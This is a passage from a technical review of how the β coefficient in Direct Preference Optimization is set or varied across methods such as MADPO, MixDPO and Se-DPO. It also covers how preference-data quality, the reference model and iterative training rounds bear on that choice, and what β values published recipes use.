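The win rates are hard to reconcile. DualLoop-DPO beat the untrained model 87% of the time. In an earlier test on 50 prompts, DPO with a fixed β of 0.2 beat the same model 92% of the time according to one judge and 84% according to the other. Two methods with such similar records would normally be close in a direct comparison. Removing the fast adjustment lowered the win rate only from 86% to 80%, so most of the advantage must come from something other than the larger β on uncertain batches.

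Chai acknowledges that the method assumes uncertainty comes from the model and not from bad labels. As a check, a judge re-evaluated 90 prompts three times and changed its verdict about 7% of the time, regardless of entropy. A judge can be consistently wrong, though, so the check doesn't show that the uncertain pairs had correct labels.

### Taking the gap from a reward model

Rho's Margin Adaptive DPO, or MADPO, keeps β fixed and changes the weight of each pair. A reward model first estimates the reward gap r between the recorded winner and loser. The weight is

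w = σ(c·r)/σ(r)

The factor c is above 1 for gaps smaller than a threshold τ and below 1 for larger gaps. In one experiment, c has a maximum of 4 and τ is 7. A gap of 7 corresponds to a 99.9% preference, so almost every realistic pair counts as a close call.

If the reward gaps are accurate and the data contain votes in both directions, the implicit reward margin for a close call settles at c·r. With c = 4 and β = 0.1, a 60% preference gets a target of 16 nats, which is four times its usual target and the same as a β of 0.025 would give. The weighting doesn't weaken the gradient on the whole, as a smaller β would, so the model can move further on close calls without learning more slowly from them.

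Rho states that the same formula shrinks the target for clear pairs, but the proof covers only gaps below τ. Above τ, a vote against the favoured response keeps a weight of 1, so the loss is lowest at a different margin from the one the formula gives. With a gap of 8 and c = 0.5, the formula gives a margin of 4, but the loss is lowest at 7.98. Even at c = 0, the margin would fall only to 7.3. MADPO therefore does much less to shrink the target for clear pairs than the formula implies.

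The weights also discount labels that conflict with the reward model's scores. With c = 4, a label gets a weight of 1.34 if the reward model scores the preferred response higher by 1, 0.07 if it scores that response lower by 1, and close to zero if it scores it lower by 3. What Rho calls amplification of close calls is therefore partly a way of ignoring suspect labels.

This may explain why amplification produced most of the benefit. Rho measured wins minus losses against the untuned Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on Reddit summaries. DPO scored 42 to 45 points, depending on sampling temperature, and a version that only dampened clear pairs scored 48 to 52. A version that only amplified close calls scored 80 to 83. In a direct comparison, a version that did both beat the amplification-only version by 5 points when the model always chose the most probable next token, but there was no consistent difference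 otherwise.

The full method also beat β-DPO by 2 to 11 points. The experiment used one model and one task, and Rho doesn't claim that the result generalizes.

Hong, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Adaptive Preference Scaling for Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback*, take the opposite approach to close calls. They give each pair its own scaling parameter, set during training by solving a small optimization problem. Small parameters keep the two rewards similar in ambiguous pairs, while large ones let them differ more in clear pairs. They developed the method for reward models but note that it can be adapted to DPO. In DPO, a wider reward gap at the same β means a larger h, so a large scaling parameter would have the same effect on the target as a small β.

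### Drawing β from a distribution

*MixDPO* doesn't assign a β to any particular pair. It assumes that β varies randomly across judgements, learns the distribution during training, and averages over it in the loss:

loss = −log E[σ(βh)]

The learned distribution of β is the same for every pair, but averaging over it makes the effective β fall as preferences become stronger. Suppose β is 0.05 half the time and 0.15 the other half. With soft labels, the target for a 60% preference is about 4 nats, the same as with a fixed β of 0.1. The target rises from 22 to 29 nats for a 90% preference, and from 46 to 78 for a 99% preference, because near-unanimity requires a larger reward gap when some judgements come from insensitive raters.

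*MixDPO* describes the method as giving less weight to ambiguous preferences, but at h = 0 the push is the same as in DPO with the average β. The largest reduction is for labels that the policy strongly contradicts. At h = −50, the push in this example is half of DPO's, so the method is less sensitive to possible errors but slower to correct the policy when the label is right.

The experiments tested lognormal and gamma versions of the distribution. On PRISM, a dataset whose raters have diverse values, Pythia-2.8B won 51.1% of its comparisons with DPO, 59.6% with the lognormal version and 62.3% with the gamma version. On Anthropic's HH data, the lognormal version raised the win rate by about two points, but the gamma version lowered it from 69.3% to 58.2%. The gamma version lowered Llama-3.2-1B's win rate even more, from 71.6% to 54.9%.

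*MixDPO* treats the learned variance as a measure of how much preference strength varies within a dataset. The variance fell quickly on the HH data, where the raters and topics are less diverse, and stayed higher on PRISM. However, doubling every possible β and halving every h leaves the loss unchanged, so the labels alone can't determine the scale of β, which depends partly on how fast training adjusts the distribution relative to the policy. The DPO baseline used only β = 0.1, so some of the gain on PRISM may come from a better average β.

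### A separate β for each token

Some tokens in a response matter more than others. In the earlier pair of answers about a drug dose, only the decimal point matters. In *Se-DPO*, Zhao, Wang and Wu (2026) argue that the policy should be freer to change the tokens that matter most and should stay closer to the reference policy on the rest.

They estimate a token's importance from its implicit reward, which is β times the change in its log-probability. They also use the reference model's uncertainty for that token, because a large change is less informative when that uncertainty is high. A small neural network turns these two numbers into a credit for each token, and the credits average 1 across the response. The credits change during training. In one run, only 34% of the tokens in the top fifth by credit early on were still in it at the end.

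Zhao and colleagues' loss conflicts with its stated purpose. They define a token's credit as β divided by the token's own coefficient, so more credit is supposed to mean a weaker KL penalty. Under their solution for the optimal policy, the loss should multiply the token's log-ratio by that coefficient, but it multiplies it by β times the credit. If β is 0.1 and the coefficient is 0.05, the multiplier should be 0.05, but the loss uses 0.2. An important token therefore gets a stronger push in training, as it would from a larger β.

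On Llama-3-8B-Instruct with labels from ArmoRM, Se-DPO raised the AlpacaEval 2 win rate from 40.8% to 50.6% and the Arena-Hard score from 36.2% to 43.3%. But the score on MT-Bench, which tests longer conversations and scores them out of 10, fell from 8.2 to 6.9. It also fell with PairRM labels, from 8.0 to 7.4, though it rose slightly for the smaller Llama-3.2-3B. The method may improve single answers but worsen conversations, at least in the larger model.

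### Why the methods disagree

The table shows what happens under each method as a pair, batch or token becomes "stronger" by that method's own measure.

| Method | Measure of strength | Effect of greater strength |
|---|---|---|
| β-DPO | Average implicit reward margin of the batch | β rises |
| MDPO | Implicit reward margin of the pair | β rises |
| ε-DPO | Perturbation test, mostly the sign of h | β falls |
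| DualLoop-DPO | Low entropy of the batch | β falls |
| MADPO | Gap between reward-model scores | β is fixed; the target is stretched less |
| Adaptive preference scaling | Clarity of the preference, estimated in training | Rewards can differ more, as with a smaller β |
| MixDPO | None for individual pairs | Effective β falls |
| Se-DPO | Mainly the size of the token's implicit reward | Stated penalty falls, but the multiplier in the loss rises |

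Five of these methods (β-DPO, MDPO, ε-DPO, DualLoop-DPO and Se-DPO) measure preference strength with the policy being trained. A wide margin under that policy can mean that raters agree, that the pair is easy to tell apart or that the model has memorized the label. None of the methods uses repeated human votes. Rho's dataset included raters' confidence scores, but he used them only to select pairs and measured the strength of each preference with the reward model.

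Much of the remaining conflict arises because raising β strengthens the first push on a pair but lowers the target margin. For a 60% preference with a soft label, raising β from 0.1 to 0.2 doubles the first push from 0.01 to 0.02 and halves the target from 4 nats to 2. Wu and colleagues lower β on close calls to move the policy further on them, and Chai raises it for the same reason. Chai's choice makes sense in a run of 120 steps, where margins remain small. The choice in β-DPO makes sense if the run is long enough for the policy to settle near its target. The effect of geometric averaging, which also raises the effective β with preference strength, depends on the length of the run in the same way.

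A method can avoid this conflict by controlling the two effects separately. Multiplying a pair's loss by a weight changes the push but not the target. If the loss is divided by β, changing β alters the target without affecting the first push. Testing each change separately on pairs with known vote shares would show whether close calls benefit from more influence, a larger permitted gap, or neither.

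### When can β vary without breaking DPO's derivation?

DPO's derivation allows a different β for each prompt. The original objective can penalize KL divergence more heavily on some prompts than on others, because the optimal policy for one prompt doesn't depend on the rewards for another. With a coefficient β(x), the reward becomes

r(x, y) = β(x) · log[π*(y|x)/π_ref(y|x)] + β(x) · log Z(x)

Both responses in a pair answer the same prompt, so the last term is the same for both and cancels as before.

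The normalizing term doesn't cancel if the two responses have different coefficients. The same problem arises with a separate β for each token, because once two responses diverge, each later token follows a different text and has its own normalizing constant. Zhao and colleagues acknowledge this in a footnote. They treat their loss as an approximation and argue that keeping the average credit at 1 limits the error.

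Giving each pair its own β can also make the targets inconsistent when a prompt has more than two responses. Suppose A is worth one unit of reward more than B, and B one unit more than C, so A is worth two units more than C. At β = 0.1, the target gaps are 10 nats for A over B, 10 for B over C and 20 for A over C, which is consistent because the first two add up to the third. If the clearer pair, A and C, gets β = 0.2, its target falls to 10 nats, but the other two targets still require a gap of 20.

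No policy can meet all three targets, even though the preferences fit the Bradley-Terry model perfectly. With soft labels and equally common pairs, the loss is lowest when the gaps are about 6.2, 6.2 and 12.3 nats. The policy's implied preference for A over B is then 65% instead of 73%, and its implied preference for A over C is 92% instead of 88%.

If a dataset has only one pair per prompt, a per-pair β is also a per-prompt β, so this contradiction doesn't appear directly, but it can still arise when the model generalizes across similar prompts. Rules that set β from the policy's current margin also change the objective whenever the policy changes, so the proof that DPO finds the best trade-off between reward and KL divergence no longer applies.

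Rater noise is one valid reason to vary β between prompts. If λ is the KL coefficient in the original objective and s is the scale of the noise, DPO's coefficient should be λ/s. Suppose two pairs from different prompts both have a reward gap of 2.2, but raters are twice as noisy on the second prompt, so s is 1 for the first and 2 for the second. Raters then prefer the better response 90% of the time in the first pair and 75% of the time in the second. With λ = 0.1, the coefficients are 0.1 and 0.05, and both pairs get the same target of 22 nats. The clear-cut pair should have the larger β here because the two improvements are equally valuable.

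If the noise is the same and the 75% preference reflects a reward gap of only 1.1, both pairs should have β = 0.1. The target is then 11 nats for the 75% pair and 22 for the other, so the policy moves further for the more valuable improvement.

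## Do better preference data support a larger move from the reference model?

Better data usually produce a better model, but there is little direct evidence that better data justify a smaller β. Most studies of data quality keep β fixed and don't report the KL divergence, so their results don't show whether the policy moved further from the reference model or in a better direction. They do suggest that a large move requires both clear labels and responses that resemble what the policy will write once it has moved.

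### Training on the labels a small model is sure of

Afzali, Jeon and Brbić (2026), in *When Weak LLMs Speak with Confidence, Preference Alignment Gets Stronger*, used a small language model as the annotator. They trained a model with 125 or 500 million parameters on 30% of a human-labelled dataset, so that it gave each response a score, and then had it label the remaining pairs. The difference between two scores implies a preference probability p for the higher-scoring response, and the confidence in that label is

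C = 2p − 1

This is 0 for an even split, 0.4 for a 70% preference and 0.8 for 90%.

They first kept only the most confident labels and trained larger models on them. The table shows how often a separate reward model scored the trained model's response above the starting model's, averaged over three versions of the HH-RLHF data.

| Labels | OPT-1.3B | Qwen2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|
| Human labels | 65.7% | 60.4% |
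| All of the small model's labels | 66.7% | 60.8% |
| Most confident 50% | 67.8% | 64.0% |
| Most confident 30% | 70.0% | 66.9% |

Their main method, CW-DPO, keeps every pair and multiplies its loss by C. On the combined HH-RLHF data, Qwen2.5-7B reached 75.2% with CW-DPO, compared with 71.3% when trained on only the most confident 30% of pairs. The gains were smaller for the largest models. Qwen2.5-14B averaged 75.6% over three datasets with CW-DPO and 73.7% with human labels.

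Geometric averaging multiplies β by the same factor, 2p − 1, so both methods give each pair the same gradient at the start of training and differ only later.

These labels worked surprisingly well, given that the small models agreed with only 63% to 69% of unseen human labels. Their consistency probably explains part of this. The small model labels pairs it didn't train on, so its labels follow the general rules it has learned and leave out individual raters' mistakes and odd tastes. The larger models trained for five epochs, so they had time to memorize contradictory human labels.

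A consistent annotator also makes consistent mistakes. When one user wanted to avoid paying taxes, the small model preferred the reply "You can download it from your browser" with a confidence of 0.9999 (a preference of 99.995%), but the human rater chose the other reply.

The comparison with human labels may also be uneven. Each larger model was first fine-tuned on the responses marked as preferred in its own labels, and the score measures improvement over that fine-tuned model. The human-label and small-model figures therefore probably have different baselines. Each setting had only one training run, and scores often varied by two to four points between thirds of the test set.

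Afzali and colleagues used β = 0.5 throughout and didn't report KL. More consistent labels should move the policy further at a fixed β, so the reported gains may come partly from a larger move. The results don't show that also lowering β would have helped.

### Dropping the pairs a model finds hard

Gao, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Principled Data Selection for Alignment*, selected pairs by how well a model could predict them. They trained models with DPO on half of a dataset and measured the loss on the other half, averaging three measurements for each pair. A high loss means that the model did not learn to favour the preferred response, and may have learned to favour the rejected one. The ranking of pairs was fairly stable, since different models and runs learned 300 test pairs in much the same order.

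They then dropped the hardest half of UltraFeedback and trained on the rest, from easy to hard. On AlpacaEval 2, Mistral-7B's length-corrected score rose from 15.1% to 27.1%, and Llama-3-8B's rose from 18.2% to 24.9%. Llama's Arena-Hard score also rose, from 15.9% to 24.1%. Gao and colleagues acknowledge that their method tends to favour longer responses, so the uncorrected scores, which rose even more, are less informative.

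They argue that the hard pairs aren't mainly mislabelled, because performance didn't recover when they reversed the labels on the hardest 40%. This test is weaker than it looks because, if half of those labels were wrong, reversing them all would still leave half wrong, whereas dropping the pairs would remove every error. Reversing only the labels that conflicted with a reward model's scores raised Mistral's score by just 0.3 points and Llama's by 0.9. That supports their argument, as long as the reward model's scores could identify the errors.

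Their explanation is that some distinctions are too subtle for a given model. In tests with Qwen2.5, the 3B model did best when trained on the easiest 64% of the data, and the 14B model on the easiest 81%. A 7B model also benefited less from a 3B model's difficulty ranking than from its own. The same preference pair can therefore help one model and harm another.

These results conflict with the claim in *β-DPO* that close pairs are the most informative, but they fit Wu and colleagues' own finding that dropping the pairs with the largest gradients helped. A pair can be close without being hard in this sense if the model can learn how to order it from the rest of the data.

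Gao and colleagues come closest to showing that cleaner data support a larger move. The model trained on the filtered data had larger implicit reward margins on test pairs. Because β was fixed at 0.01, a larger margin means a larger h, so the policy moved further on those pairs. It also wrote better answers. But they tuned only the learning rate, so it is unclear whether the filtered data would have worked better with a different β. A larger h on test pairs also doesn't show how far the policy moved overall.

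### Does the gap matter, or the better response?

Selecting pairs by the size of the gap ignores how good the better response is. To separate the gap from the quality of the better response, Pan, Cai and colleagues (2025), in *What Matters in Data for DPO?*, used a reward model to rank five responses to each prompt. They paired them in different combinations to build datasets, then trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama model on each dataset. The scores below are length-corrected AlpacaEval 2 scores, averaged over three runs.

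| What changed | Score before | Score after |
|---|---|---|
| Preferred response from second-worst to best, rejected response always worst | 25.8% | 36.5% |
| Rejected response from second-best to worst, preferred response always best | 33.6% | 36.5% |
| Average gap from 1.92 to 3.54 reward points, same preferred responses | 31.6% | 33.0% |
| Average gap from 1.34 to 4.51 reward points, same preferred responses | 28.4% | 29.2% |

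Better preferred responses helped much more than a wider gap between preferred and rejected responses. But when Pan and colleagues used a smaller dataset, Open Assistant 2, every combination left the model worse at following precise instructions than it was before DPO.

They explain the result with a formula for the DPO optimum. If π_w is the distribution of preferred responses, π_l is the distribution of rejected ones, and the two responses in a pair are independent draws, then

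π(y) ∝ π_ref(y) · [π_w(y)/π_l(y)]^(1/β)

When β = 1 and the rejected responses come from the reference policy, the optimal policy reproduces π_w. Pan and colleagues conclude that the preferred responses limit how good the model can become.

That limit is much less clear at the usual values of β. Suppose 20% of the reference policy's responses cite a source, the rejected responses come from that policy, and 30% of the preferred responses cite one. The optimal policy then cites a source 30% of the time at β = 1 and 98% of the time at β = 0.1. A small β exaggerates whatever distinguishes the preferred responses from the rejected ones, so the policy can become better than the preferred responses if that difference reflects quality. This could explain both the gain from weaker models' pairs and the runaway growth in bold headings that Geng and colleagues found.

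The formula also implies a risk when the two responses in a pair come from very different sources. If a feature appears in some preferred responses but never in the rejected ones, the ratio is infinite and DPO has no finite optimum at any β. Pairing a strong model's answers with a weak model's may produce many such features, including some unrelated to quality.

### Why sharp labels on distant responses don't help much

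As training proceeds, the policy needs preference data on the responses it is starting to produce. Suppose A and B are both good answers and C is a poor one. Raters prefer A to B 70% of the time and B to C 98.2% of the time, so under the Bradley-Terry model they prefer A to C 99.2% of the time. Once the policy rarely writes answers like C, the choice between A and B matters most.

Comparisons with C give very little information about the choice between A and B. To learn from them how much better A is than B, the model would have to distinguish a 99.2% preference over C from a 98.2% one. This takes nearly 80 times as many votes as comparing A with B directly to the same precision. A dataset's labels could therefore be almost unanimous and almost error-free but offer little guidance for a policy that has already improved.

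In the theory behind χPO, this problem is a lack of coverage. Pan and colleagues prove a result for an extreme case, where DPO never changes the probability of a response that couldn't appear in the data. The result can't hold exactly for a language model, because its parameters affect many responses at once.

Under IPO, the source of the responses also changes the target. In the example, suppose 90% of the sampled responses are like C and the rest are split evenly between A and B. At β = 0.1, the target gap between A and B is 0.3 nats. If only 10% are like C, the gap is 1.8 nats, with the same preferences and β. In *How Sampling Shapes LLM Alignment*, Chen and colleagues prove more generally that when a few good responses compete and most others are clearly worse, sampling the good ones more often widens the gaps between them.

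Pan and colleagues added fresh data, with rejected responses taken from the model's own output. With high-quality preferred responses, making 10% of the data fresh raised the AlpacaEval 2 score from 34.5% to 39.4%. With poor preferred responses, the score rose only from 25.8% to 27.7%. Increasing the share to 20% brought no further gain in either case.

Fresh rejected responses can also extend DPO's penalty beyond a fixed set of responses. If the preferred responses stay fixed and every rejected response comes from the current policy, Pan and colleagues show that the DPO gradient for small β is approximately that of

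fine-tuning loss on preferred responses + (β/2) · KL(π ‖ π_ref)

This is a true KL penalty on the policy's own responses, although at β = 0.1 its weight is only 0.05. The formula also implies that the rejected responses contribute little beyond this penalty. In the experiments, this form of DPO scored 37.6% on UltraFeedback, compared with 35.8% for ordinary fine-tuning on the same preferred responses. On Open Assistant 2, the scores were 19.0% and 18.7%.

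Generating new responses during training helps only if the annotator can judge them. Afzali and colleagues had Qwen2.5-3B generate new pairs during training and used their small annotator model to label them. The trained model beat its starting point on 55.1% of dialogue prompts and 46.2% of summaries. When a separate reward model of about the same size as the annotator labeled the pairs instead, those figures were 85.3% and 66.9%. Weighting by confidence made little difference.

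They attribute the failure to the annotator's training data, which contained only older responses. The comparison with training on a fixed dataset is less clear, because the paper gives two different dialogue figures for that setup, 61.3% and 73.3%. The online results still show that an annotator's confidence on familiar responses doesn't guarantee good labels once the policy's responses change.

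### What happens over repeated rounds

Many developers train in rounds, using the latest model to generate responses for the next round. Chen and colleagues describe this process with two settings: λ, the share of sampled responses that come from the current policy, and α, how closely the reference follows that policy. The reference stays fixed when α is 0 and is replaced completely each round when α is 1. Their β is larger when the KL penalty is weaker, so the formulas here restate their results with a larger β meaning a stronger penalty.

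Suppose raters prefer A to B, B to C and C to A, each with probability p. With a uniform reference, IPO should settle on giving each response a third of the time. Starting nearby, it does so only if

β > λ(p − 0.5)/√(3(1 − α²))

With a fixed reference and only fresh responses, sharper preferences require a larger β. The policy keeps shifting from one response to the next if β is below a threshold, which is 0.06 for a 60% preference, 0.12 for 70% and 0.23 for 90%. Updating the reference also raises the threshold, to 0.26 for a 70% preference at α = 0.9.

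When the preferences form a consistent ranking and the reference is always the previous policy, the policy eventually gives only the top-ranked response, whatever β is. A partly updated reference prevents complete collapse but weakens the penalty. For example, β = 0.1 with α = 0.9 has the same possible end points as β = 0.01 with a fixed reference. Accurate labels don't stop the policy from concentrating on one response, because it is the response that raters prefer.

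Chen and colleagues found the same patterns when they built preferences from HelpSteer, a public dataset of rated responses. They simulated 118 cases with cycles and 4,924 with consistent rankings, each with four responses. Larger values of α or λ/β made the policy oscillate more strongly in the cases with cycles and become more concentrated in those with consistent rankings. The simulations updated the policy with the exact formula instead of training a language model, so they leave out the effects of short runs and limited data.

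### The best β depends on the reference model

Two models trained on the same data can need different values of β. Liu, Liu and Cohan (2024), in *Understanding Reference Policies in Direct Preference Optimization*, trained two 7-billion-parameter models on UltraFeedback and chose checkpoints by validation loss. The table gives the models' length-corrected AlpacaEval 2 scores.

| β | Mistral-7B | Tulu-2-7B |
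|---|---|---|
| Before DPO | 7.57 | 8.50 |
| 0.1 | 14.03 | 9.38 |
| 0.05 | 13.29 | 9.96 |
| 0.02 | 16.06 | 10.46 |
| 0.01 | **16.25** | 7.86 |
| 0.005 | 12.36 | degenerate text |

Mistral's two best scores are too close to show which β was better. β = 0.01 worked well for Mistral but left Tulu worse than before DPO. Both models were trained on the same pairs, so label quality can't explain that difference.

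Fitting the labels better didn't always improve the answers. Mistral gave the preferred response the higher probability in 70% of validation pairs at β = 0.005 and 50% at β = 0.1, but its AlpacaEval score was lower at β = 0.005. Liu and colleagues also found that a small β led to extreme probability changes for some tokens, which they think makes the model unstable.

They then kept the same starting model but measured its log-ratios against a more capable reference. This helped only when the two models were similar, probably in architecture or pre-training data. With a separate reference, the policy differs from the reference before training starts, so β no longer just limits movement from the starting point. The penalty also pulls the policy toward the reference, which can help, but may not if the two models are incompatible.

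*Direct Preference Optimization with Rating Information* (2026) separates trust in the data from the KL penalty. It keeps β at 0.1 and adds a second coefficient, β₁, for how much to trust numerical ratings of the responses. A smaller β₁ means more trust. For Zephyr-7B, the AlpacaEval win rate was 11.7% at β₁ = 1, 23.4% at 0.1 and 15.2% at 0.008, so more trust in the ratings helped only up to a point. The best settings were different for SmolLM2, another family of models, so β₁ can't be set from the ratings alone.

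### β in published recipes

Liu and colleagues report that two earlier open models, Zephyr and Tulu 2, used β = 0.1. Pan and colleagues describe values between 0.03 and 0.1 as common. Individual studies from 2025 and 2026 cover a wider range.

| Study | β | Learning rate | Epochs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gao and colleagues | 0.01 | Tuned for each model | 1 |
| *Direct Preference Optimization with Rating Information* | 0.1 | 1 × 10⁻⁶ | Not stated |
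| Afzali and colleagues | 0.5 | 5 × 10⁻⁶ | 5 |

These are research setups, and developers of large production models may use other values. Two of the studies also differ in ways that could affect the best β. Afzali and colleagues trained for longer and updated only a small set of added parameters.

*The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* links β to data quality. It recommends 0.01 only for extremely clean data that must produce a large shift, 0.05 for good data, 0.1 as a default and 0.2 for noisy data. It reserves 0.5 for safety training that must not damage existing abilities. The guide gives no experiment to support these values. Mistral's best result in the Liu experiment came at β = 0.01 on UltraFeedback, which Gao and colleagues say contains mislabelled pairs, so a small β doesn't always require very clean data.

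β values from different recipes are also hard to compare, partly because the same β implies a different KL coefficient when raters are noisier, as *Disentangling Optimization Scale from Preference Scale in DPO* shows.

Some DPO variants also put β on a different scale by averaging log-probabilities over the tokens in a response instead of adding them. For two 200-token responses, this divides h by 200, so β = 20 in the averaged loss gives the same margin as β = 0.1 in ordinary DPO. A β of 2 or 10 in an averaged loss is therefore not necessarily a strong penalty. If the responses have different lengths, there is no exact conversion.

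### The experiment that would answer the question

A literature search found no experiment that varied label sharpness and β together, measured KL divergence, and used an independent judge to rate quality. Such an experiment could start with pairs that have many votes, sharpen their soft labels by a known factor k, and train at several values of β for each k. The algebra predicts that runs with the same ratio k/β will have the same optimum. If those runs ended at different distances from the reference model or with different quality, the cause would probably be the path or length of training.

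Such an experiment would need closely spaced values of β. *The Viscosity of Logic* (2026) sweeps β and tests abilities separately from the margins that DPO optimizes. It reports that a model can switch between favouring correct and incorrect answers on these tests as β changes, and that results can depend on the path of training. If β often has such irregular effects, a comparison of two or three values could easily miss the best one.
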